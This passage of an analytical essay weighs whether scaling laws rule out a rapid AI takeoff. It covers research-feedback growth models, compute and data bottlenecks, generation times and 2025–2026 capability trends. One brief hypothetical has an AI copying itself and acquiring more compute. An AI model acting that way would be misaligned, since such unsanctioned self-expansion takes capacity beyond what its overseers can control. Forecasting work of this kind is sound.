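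Chollet favours something like the ensemble view. He argues that all intelligence is specialised, and cites a theorem that no method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is far more regular than the average possible world, and illustrates this with methods for predicting a biased coin. One method always gives heads a 73% chance. Another, Laplace's rule, starts with no preference and learns the coin's bias from the tosses. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next toss a chance of

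(h + 1)/(n + 2)

of landing heads.

A general method can need only slightly more bits to encode the tosses than a specialised one. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the specialised method needs about 840 bits for 1,000 tosses, and Laplace's rule needs only about four more. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the specialised method uses about 1,400 bits more than necessary because it still assumes 73%. But the coins in this example differ only in their probability of heads, while law and chemistry may have much less in common.

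The human brain offers evidence for both views. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, and become more specialised in human faces by nine months. But in people born blind, the part of the cortex that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading Braille. A general learning method could produce these specialised skills from different experience, roughly as one training procedure teaches a language model many subjects. If so, a better method would help in every field, but the system would still need data or experiments from each one.

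### How small leads decide outcomes

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, disputes an argument very similar to the five-step chain. According to that argument, many important problems become dramatically harder as they grow, so even a superhuman AI could solve only slightly larger ones than people can. The technologist Ramez Naam's numerical version assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as they are, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself.

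Branwen points out that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. Naam's calculation also assumes that the AI has a fixed amount of computation, whereas a capable system could earn or acquire more. Laws about how difficulty grows deliberately omit constant factors, so the same law can apply to two competitors even when better code or specialised chips make one many times faster.

An agent can also often change the problem, for instance by accepting an approximate answer. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a classic example of a problem that becomes intractable in the worst case. Yet researchers have found the exact shortest route for a set of 85,900 cities. For a set of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible, which is close enough for a delivery company.

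Branwen's most important point for a fixed exponent is that a small advantage can decide a contest. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player in history, reached a peak rating of about 2882, while the leading program, Komodo, was rated 3358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in each game. If we ignore draws and treat that as its chance of winning, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Komodo has this advantage even though chess becomes steeply harder to analyse with every extra move, for programs as well as people.

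The same holds for two AI developers with the same exponent. Suppose one's algorithms are ten times as efficient as the other's and both always use equal physical compute. With an exponent of 1/6, the leader's reducible loss stays 32% lower however much compute they both add, because diminishing returns slow both equally. To catch up without better algorithms, the other developer would need ten times the leader's compute.

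This is a strong objection to the claim that a fixed exponent makes advanced AI harmless or unimportant, but a weaker one to step 5, because winning a contest is different from making faster progress. One laboratory's lead over another does not make a disease easier to cure. One developer could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else while its capability followed a smooth curve with no takeoff point.

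### When the constants run out

The best reply to Branwen is that constants can improve only so far. Cannell compares AI with video games, where each new generation of hardware allowed new techniques and programmers soon found most of what it could do. Even the cleverest programmer couldn't make a modern game engine run on a 1970s Atari console. Designs eventually reach the Pareto frontier, where engineers can improve one quality only by sacrificing another. Cannell believes that evolution and human researchers have converged on much the same kind of neural network, so a design many times better is unlikely to remain undiscovered.

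The comparison with games is less reassuring than it sounds. A reader replied that game companies try to satisfy customers with as little labour as possible, so much of their software is far less efficient than it could be. Hobbyists have made elaborate animations with 64-kilobyte programs. AI developers have more reason to save compute, but if programmers' time has been the main constraint, AI systems that can program cheaply could find savings that people never had time to look for.

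We can roughly estimate what a finite supply of improvements could still achieve. According to a guess in another reply to Cannell, software could become 10 to 1,000 times as efficient before further progress had to wait for new hardware. If software improves tenfold and chips become 700 times as energy-efficient, matching Cannell's estimate for the brain, effective compute rises 7,000-fold for the same energy. With an exponent of 1/6, the reducible loss then falls by a factor of 4.4. If software instead improves a thousandfold and chips reach Landauer's limit for a single bit, the loss falls by a factor of almost 80, though no real chip could get that far without reversible computing.

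If the error per step falls in proportion to the reducible loss, a system that now has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps would have the same chance of completing about 300 in the first case and 5,400 in the second. Increasing power from the one gigawatt used by a data centre to the roughly 20,000 gigawatts used by all of humanity would lower the loss by another factor of about five.

Cannell uses a similar calculation to argue against an overnight takeoff. In 2023 he put the world's stock of high-end AI chips at under a million, enough for about 10^26 operations a day. If training a human-level system takes 10^26 operations and each further level takes ten times as many, all those chips could not train a system at the next level within a week. If training a human-level system takes only 10^24, they might train one about three levels above human. Manufacturers have since made many more chips,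 but on his assumptions ten times as many would add only one level to what a week of training could reach.

His calculation fixes the compute needed for each level, so it leaves out algorithmic improvements along the way. A finite supply of such improvements limits how far AI can eventually go, but a developer could use it up in one year or fifty, depending on who or what does the research.

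## Could self-improvement take off even if the exponent is fixed?

The last step of the argument assumes that AI systems will never speed up AI research enough to matter. I. J. Good assumed the opposite in a 1965 passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writing that once a machine could far surpass people at designing machines, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

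Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better again, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good requires, yet no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. The outcome depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them, which economists model with a standard equation.

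### A model of research that feeds on itself

The equation comes from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same work takes half the computation. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant that sets the units,

dA/dt = A^(1−b)·R^k.

The left side is how fast efficiency improves. The power b measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and k measures how much extra research effort helps. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth, A^(−b)·R^k. If b is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth the same researchers can produce.

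The ratio k/b is the returns to research, r. When research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as effort, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so R is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate becomes A^(k−b), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(b−k) times as long as the one before. Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1, exponential if r is exactly 1, and slower than exponential if r is below 1. (The power p that Ord uses for the same purpose is 1 − b + k.)

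The table takes b as 1 and the first doubling as 12 months.

| | k = 1.2 | k = 1 | k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 87% | 100% | 123% |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 70 months | 120 months | 363 months |

With k at 1.2, the doubling times add up to a finite total of 12/(1 − 0.87), or about 93 months if the 0.87 is left unrounded. The equation reaches infinity at that date, a point mathematicians call a singularity. With k at 0.7, a thousandfold gain takes thirty years.

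A k of 1.2 is generous, because it means twice as many researchers achieve more than twice as much. Economists usually assume that k is at most 1, since people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. If k is 1 and b is 0.83, r is still 1.2, but the singularity is about 110 months away instead of 93. A k above 1 might still be reasonable if better software also makes each AI researcher more capable. The ratio r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, and the separate values of b and k determine how sharply.

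### Where the fixed exponent enters

The scaling exponent a does not appear in the growth equation. It can affect a takeoff only by changing how much a gain in efficiency increases research effort. The following illustration, which is not a forecast, shows how much a takeoff depends on the size of that increase.

Suppose a laboratory uses every gain in efficiency to make a single AI researcher more capable. Suppose also that ability grows only with the logarithm of effective compute, and that research effort, R, is proportional to ability. Each doubling of efficiency then adds a fixed amount to R instead of doubling it. Let R start at 1 and rise by 1 with each doubling, and keep b at 1 and k at 1.2, the values that led to a singularity before. After one doubling, the percentage growth rate of efficiency is 15% above its initial value. After two doublings it is 7% below that value, and after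 ten it is about 1/58 of it. A larger k would only delay this decline, because any positive power of A eventually outgrows any power of its logarithm.

If the laboratory instead runs more copies of the AI researcher it already has, doubling the efficiency doubles the number of copies. This is true whether a is 1/6 or 1/12. Other relationships between efficiency and research effort lie between these cases or beyond them:

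| How research effort grows with software efficiency | Value of r needed for hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|
| As the logarithm of efficiency | No value is high enough |
| As its sixth root, in step with one over the reducible loss when a is 1/6 | Above 6 |
| In proportion, by running more copies | Above 1 |
| As its square, if ability rises very steeply as loss falls | Above 1/2 |

The second row is the strongest argument that a fixed exponent implies no takeoff, but it assumes that a developer must use efficiency gains to lower loss. A developer can run more copies instead whenever they contribute more. Ord treats a model based on copies as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

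A thousand copies of a system that can't design a useful experiment may be no better than one, so the proportional case applies only once AI systems can do the whole job. That case also describes growth in the number of AI workers, not in their intelligence. Ord calls it a "labour explosion" and says nobody using this approach has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

A laboratory could also benefit from both effects at once. Suppose that k and b are 1, that the number of researchers is proportional to A, and that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A. Then efficiency grows at a rate of A·log A. Ord shows that this gives doubly exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking but efficiency never becomes infinite in finite time. The feedback fades if the logarithmic effect acts alone, but adding that effect to a growing number of researchers makes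 the feedback accelerate.

### How large is r?

The most detailed case for a value above 1 is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought. It uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean accelerating progress from better software alone, with no additional chips. The scenario begins when AI systems can do every task in AI research.

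Because r is a ratio of growth rates, researchers can estimate it from human work before any such system exists. In one rough estimate covering algorithms of all kinds, the median algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American employment in programming and degrees in computer science grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. Forethought trusts this estimate less than several by Epoch AI, which use the number of researchers in each field.

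| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (planning under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logical puzzles known as satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these, where the uncertainty range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. It also mentions preliminary work suggesting that r is at least as high for language models. The figures measure training efficiency. They leave out later improvements, such as fine-tuning and software that lets a model use tools, and entirely new abilities. Forethought thinks each omission could raise r by up to a factor of two, and its best guess for r is 1 to 4.

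Holding hardware fixed should lower the estimate. In the historical data, researchers had more compute every year, so they could test ideas at scales nobody had been able to try before. Forethought therefore lowers its range to about 0.5–2, which includes both outcomes.

Another reason for caution is that Gundlach and colleagues' yearly gains depend on scale. They are 1.2 times at small scale and 2.1 times at the scale of 2023 models, and the choice between these rates changes r about fourfold. Some of the apparent return to research therefore came from larger computers, and old innovations would stop gaining value if computers stopped growing. A new architecture could still bring a large gain at today's scale, so the small-scale rate is probably too pessimistic.

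Forethought expects r to fall eventually. It must be zero at the physical limits of software, where no amount of research would help. Forethought argues that training the first fully automated researchers will probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that their software will still be far from those limits. If r falls below 1 after a hundredfold gain, the explosion ends there.

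An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of fast progress either. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. It put the doubling time of software efficiency at about six months and guessed that this extra labour could shorten it to one or two months. Suppose it drops to one month, with k at 1 and r at 0.7. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in just under a year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

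In the slowing case, progress is markedly faster than before for several months because AI systems have taken over the research. This meets the definition of a takeoff point even though growth isn't hyperbolic and no scaling exponent changes.

However, the size of the initial burst is uncertain. The first systems to match human experts might need to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

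### Would the experiments run out of compute?

AI research depends on experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, most of them may spend their time waiting for chips.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by a co-author of Forethought's analysis, sets out a precise version of this objection from Epoch AI. It uses a formula from economics for how well one input can replace another. If L is the amount of AI labour, K the amount of compute, and the two have equal weight, the pace of progress is

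Y = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of L times K, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, progress can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its current pace, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. The table shows the pace of progress when only labour increases.

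| AI labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 4.9 times | 2 times |
| 100,000 times | 316 times | 20 times | 5.5 times | 2 times |
| Unlimited | No maximum | 32 times | 5.7 times | 2 times |

Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, but pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to about −0.4. If ρ were the same for AI research, progress could never reach six times its current speed. Near that speed, extra researchers would add almost nothing while ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would slow. With ρ at that value, Epoch AI expected a software-only explosion to end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

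Even the first column is less favourable than the simple growth model. If research effort grows only as the square root of labour, k is effectively halved, and so is r. Forethought also halved its range, from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

The post gives several reasons to expect ρ to be closer to 0 in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists usually measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, so applying their estimates to a thousandfold change extrapolates far beyond the data. Over longer periods their estimates tend to approach 0, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. Reorganising might take a factory years but fast AI researchers only weeks. Those studies also measure the effect of adding workers, while a software explosion would also make the workers smarter and faster.

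Better software also lets a fixed number of chips run more experiments. If training a model of a given quality takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that quality. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and that fixed hardware limits those. The post argues that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. If these experiments were the main constraint, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

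This is a good reply about near-frontier experiments, but it doesn't remove the dependence on compute in general. The total supply of compute grew enormously over the same ten years, so we can't tell from the record what would have happened without that growth.

Another objection, from a reader of the post, is that the maximum in Epoch AI's argument depends on an arbitrary starting point. If a world had today's chips but only a single slow researcher called Bob, the formula with ρ at −0.4 would imply that even billions of superintelligent researchers could barely make progress six times as fast as Bob. Today's laboratories, with far fewer people, are clearly much more than six times as fast. Using the formula therefore requires evidence about how scarce compute is relative to labour now, as well as a value for ρ.

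The post says ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, in which case limited compute would make little difference early on. The table only partly supports this. A thousandfold increase in labour speeds progress up 32-fold if ρ is 0 but 10-fold if it is −0.2, though either would be dramatic. The post tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Its writer, one of the main proponents of a software explosion, therefore considers the compute objection strong enough to make that outcome less likely than not.

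### The time each generation takes

Every model so far treats improvement as continuous. In practice, researchers have an idea, test it and train a new system before that system can help them. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

He compares the process with feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are too short for people to notice, but in AI development they can last for months.

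Let T_n be the length of the nth generation and ΔA_n the improvement that it brings. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time;
- the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite, so that the improvements do not level off.

A finite number of generations, each with a finite improvement, can only produce a finite total. But if infinitely many generations take place before some date and their improvements add up without limit, capability must pass every finite level by then.

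The two conditions are independent. If generation times shrink as 1/n, their sum is infinite and there is no singularity, even if each generation multiplies capability by a very large factor. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability. A shrinking doubling time is not enough for a singularity, because it can also shrink when generations take the same time but bring larger gains.

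Ray Solomonoff, whose work on prediction also underlies the compression argument, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But the doublings can't keep getting shorter like this forever, because a factory needs time to build each new generation of chips, however fast the designers think.

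Training has a similar but less rigid constraint. Forethought points out that a laboratory can use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for training a better model. Ord accepts that generation times can fall a long way but thinks it very unlikely that they can get arbitrarily close to zero. The shortest loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software around itself in seconds, improve only a small part of what makes a system good at research.

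A minimum generation time would affect the example with k at 1.2 only in its last months. Suppose that each generation doubles efficiency and takes at least a month. The doubling time falls from 12 months to one after 18 doublings, which take about 85 months and make software some 260,000 times as efficient. After that, efficiency doubles every month, whereas without the minimum it would become infinite eight months later. If each generation could more than double efficiency, growth could keep accelerating, though still without a singularity.

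Ord thinks progress could plausibly go from an exponential at human speed, through a period of acceleration, to a much faster exponential at machine speed, and then level off near some limit. The start of the acceleration is a takeoff point. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which doesn't change the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of human progress every year and many of the same dangers. His result is therefore a strong objection to a singularity, but not to a takeoff.

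### Can a system supply its own data?

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall starts from Nick Bostrom's equation, in which a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. In the growth model, the linear case corresponds to k = 1 and b = 2, or r = 1/2.

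Benthall looks for that resistance in prediction, which he regards as an essential part of intelligence. On fixed hardware, a system that already reasons perfectly can improve only by getting more data, which it can't do just by rewriting itself. It has to interact with what it predicts. If useful data become harder to collect as the system improves, resistance rises and the explosion may fail. Benthall says this argument isn't decisive, because the difficulty of collecting data depends on the environment.

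The best reply is that for some important tasks, the environment is inside the computer. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how an AI system can generate many mathematical problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and use them to train its successor. Like AlphaGo Zero's games against itself, these problems add no information about the outside world, but a learner with limited computation can still learn from them because it hasn't worked out everything that follows from the rules it has. Finzi and colleagues' work on structure suggests that more computation can make more of the same data useful. Much of AI research also takes place on computers, where a system can run an experiment and learn from the result.

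The 2026 version of the data objection is about which skills a system can learn this way. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that AI research itself includes many skills that take real experience to acquire, such as judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects, and running a computing cluster the size of a small city. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, gathering enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to learn from them would probably fail. He expects delays like these to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

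Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, reports a shortage of experts today. He needs skilled attackers to make tasks that teach a model to resist malicious instructions, and the number available to hire is limited. Making the tasks too quickly produces poor ones. Using AI to make them is difficult where a model doesn't yet understand the work well enough to produce realistic examples.

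Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's analysis, replies in the same article that a system could learn from much less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice. If AI researchers found an equally efficient learning method, it should transfer between fields even though the skills don't, just as someone who moves from law to medicine doesn't have to relearn how to read. Davidson also expects money to help, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

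The way people learn shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that an automated laboratory could discover how to do it in a few months. Reed doubts that AI researchers trained on existing methods will be good at inventing a new one. But he estimates that missing data would add years to a takeoff. This would give governments and companies more time to react, but it would not prevent the takeoff. A lack of data would do that only if progress needed a steady supply of new human or physical data, and AI systems could not learn to collect that data faster or do without it.

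### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the broadest case against an intelligence explosion. He disputes the strong claim that a sustained period of accelerating growth will leave machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it.

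One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because research effort rose 18-fold. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

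The growth model accounts for ideas getting harder to find through b, and the chip figures are less discouraging than they look. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes about 21 doublings, while the 18-fold increase in research effort is about four. That implies an r of about 5, close to the values of 5 to 7 that Forethought cites for hardware and says may be somewhat too high. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find, as long as the research workforce grows fast enough. In the example with b at 1 and k at 1.2, maintaining the original growth rate after ten doublings takes about 320 times as much research, but there are 1,024 times as many AI researchers to do it.

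Another of Thorstad's reasons is that bottlenecks limit the total speed-up. If nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the last tenth can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but it allows the tenfold speed-up that Ord considers dangerous, and it assumes that researchers can't find another way to do the slow part. Physical constraints, Thorstad's next reason, also ensure that growth ends, but they don't determine how far it goes first.

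His last objection comes closest to the idea of a fixed exponent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement on standard measures. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows this slowly, it can grow exponentially only if computing power grows faster than exponentially.

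Part of the answer is that some of these measures, such as the Elo ratings for chess and Go, are already logarithmic. More importantly, the feedback in Forethought's model comes from the size of the research workforce and doesn't require AI systems to become millions of times more intelligent.

This reply leaves much of Thorstad's argument unanswered, because a larger workforce is not the same as a vastly superior mind. A million AI researchers as good as the best human ones might soon design something better, but the growth model doesn't show how much better.

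He is also right about some of the earlier arguments. In Bostrom's best-known example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity in 18 months. The example assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it improves, partly on the grounds that computing power had doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But chip research effort had risen 18-fold. Newer models use more cautious assumptions, in which progress gets harder and acceleration comes only from the growing number of AI researchers.

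Thorstad's best example of how such models fail is human population. A 1960 model projected from past growth that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projections he cites have the population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100. The economist Michael Kremer later found that population growth had indeed sped up substantially over the past million years, but nobody could have told from that acceleration when it would end.

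The same is true of r. Thorstad objects that a high return to research at one moment doesn't show that it will last through many rounds of self-improvement. Ord similarly concludes from the mathematics that, unless we assume a particular formula, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. An r above 1 today would be evidence that progress could accelerate once AI systems take over the research, but r could still fall below 1 after three doublings or after thirty.

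## Is AI progress speeding up as a takeoff would require?

We may already be able to tell from the record of AI progress whether feedback has begun. If developers have only been improving the constants, effective compute should grow by about the same factor each year, and each tenfold increase should give roughly the same gain on a logarithmic scale of ability. The length of task that AI systems can manage would then double at regular intervals. If AI systems have begun to speed up their own development, those intervals should shorten by more than extra chips, staff and money can explain.

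### Two records of progress

No single test can cover many years of AI progress, because a test hard enough for this year's models would have been too hard for every model of five years ago. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks instead. It gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's result rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, much as in item response theory. Older and newer benchmarks can be placed on one scale because some models have been tested on both. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 75, and the index covers only the kinds of task that people turn into benchmarks.

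Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score on the index grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. It has grown at roughly that rate since. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of trend to four measures of capability and compared how well each trend predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. The pace on the index seems to have changed once, around the time developers adopted a new kind of training, and then stayed steady, whereas feedback would make it keep rising.

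METR instead measures AI systems by human working time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how the original study pooled three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems designed to take a full day, and measured difficulty by how long human experts needed. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find its time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, or that it could replace someone for two hours of an ordinary day. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear criteria for success, which ordinary work often lacks.

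METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. The new version raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute has since estimated a doubling time of about four months for the horizon at 80% success. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The time horizon therefore can't show whether progress has sped up again since then.

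The index seems to rise linearly and the time horizon exponentially, but the two agree quite well. The technologist Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five index points correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months, so in a year models move from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks.

The pace since 2024 also fits a constant return to effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope of 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the estimates Ord cites, the index should rise by about 16 points a year without any feedback from AI. This is close to the actual rise, but the evidence is weakened by how the slope was estimated.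 It comes from comparing different models, and newer ones have had better algorithms as well as more compute, so some of the gains attributed to compute may have come from algorithms. A constant slope also doesn't explain why the index rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024, when training compute was already growing four- or fivefold a year.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

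Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask whether AI systems could keep progress accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on a loop with three links:

1. A more capable model makes research more productive. Let s be the proportional gain in research effort for each extra index point.
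2. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient. The return on this effort is r, as in the growth model.
3. More efficient algorithms make the next model more capable, by 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

The loop's strength is the product of the three numbers, 6.5·r·s. If it is above 1, progress accelerates by itself, but if it is below 1, progress slows down unless developers keep adding people and chips.

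They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The loop then sustains itself only if s exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate s, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. The difference is 16 points. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Even if this is true, productivity rose by only about 9% per point, and the strength of the loop is 0.56. They conclude that feedback can't yet sustain an acceleration, but they think s is rising, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones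 did.

This conclusion depends on two very uncertain numbers. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but r could be higher than 1. In one of the paper's estimates, which includes every stage of development, efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would raise r to about 2.1.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength if r is 1 | Loop strength if r is 2.1 |
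|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop sustains itself only if both numbers are at the high end. There is also reason to expect a lower r, because research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

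The formula also assumes that better algorithms can fully replace extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements have saved more compute at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available compute. In that case, capability would stall whenever compute stopped growing, even if AI systems did all the research. They add that researchers may have found algorithms that need scale because compute was growing, so a laboratory with fixed compute might look for different ones.

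The loop's strength might not stay above 1. AI systems help most where a computer can easily check the result, as when they make existing code run faster. Suppose that two processes each account for half the computation in training, and AI systems make one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computation falls by slightly less than half, and further progress then depends almost entirely on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. While it lasted, it could look like the beginning of a takeoff. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists wrote that the evidence for such bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

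Naam is more sceptical. In a September 2026 essay, he calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. If r is 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a loop that weak means research became only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 points.

Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own work. Token use per researcher rose 124-fold, but the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship is a power law, its exponent is about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of research, because a laboratory's chips limit how many it can run, however good its agents are, and because well-chosen and pointless experiments count equally.

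Naam also points to how often OpenAI's models completed research tasks without help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time stayed at roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, while the index implied about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark's time horizon as a measure of research ability. The lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because researchers choose the tasks and may have chosen harder ones as the models got better.

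The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. According to a summary of their work on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Their model of self-improvement suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

A scaling law with a small exponent predicts rising costs, but rising costs don't rule out a takeoff if the number of AI researchers grows fast enough. Whether costs rise also depends on the unit of progress. If every five index points double the time horizon, an extra hour of task length becomes more expensive only when the cost of a point rises by more than about 15% with each point gained. Spending is also hard to compare over time because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, no standard price index suits AI research, where computing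 gets cheaper quickly and wages don't.

### Do more agents make more discoveries?

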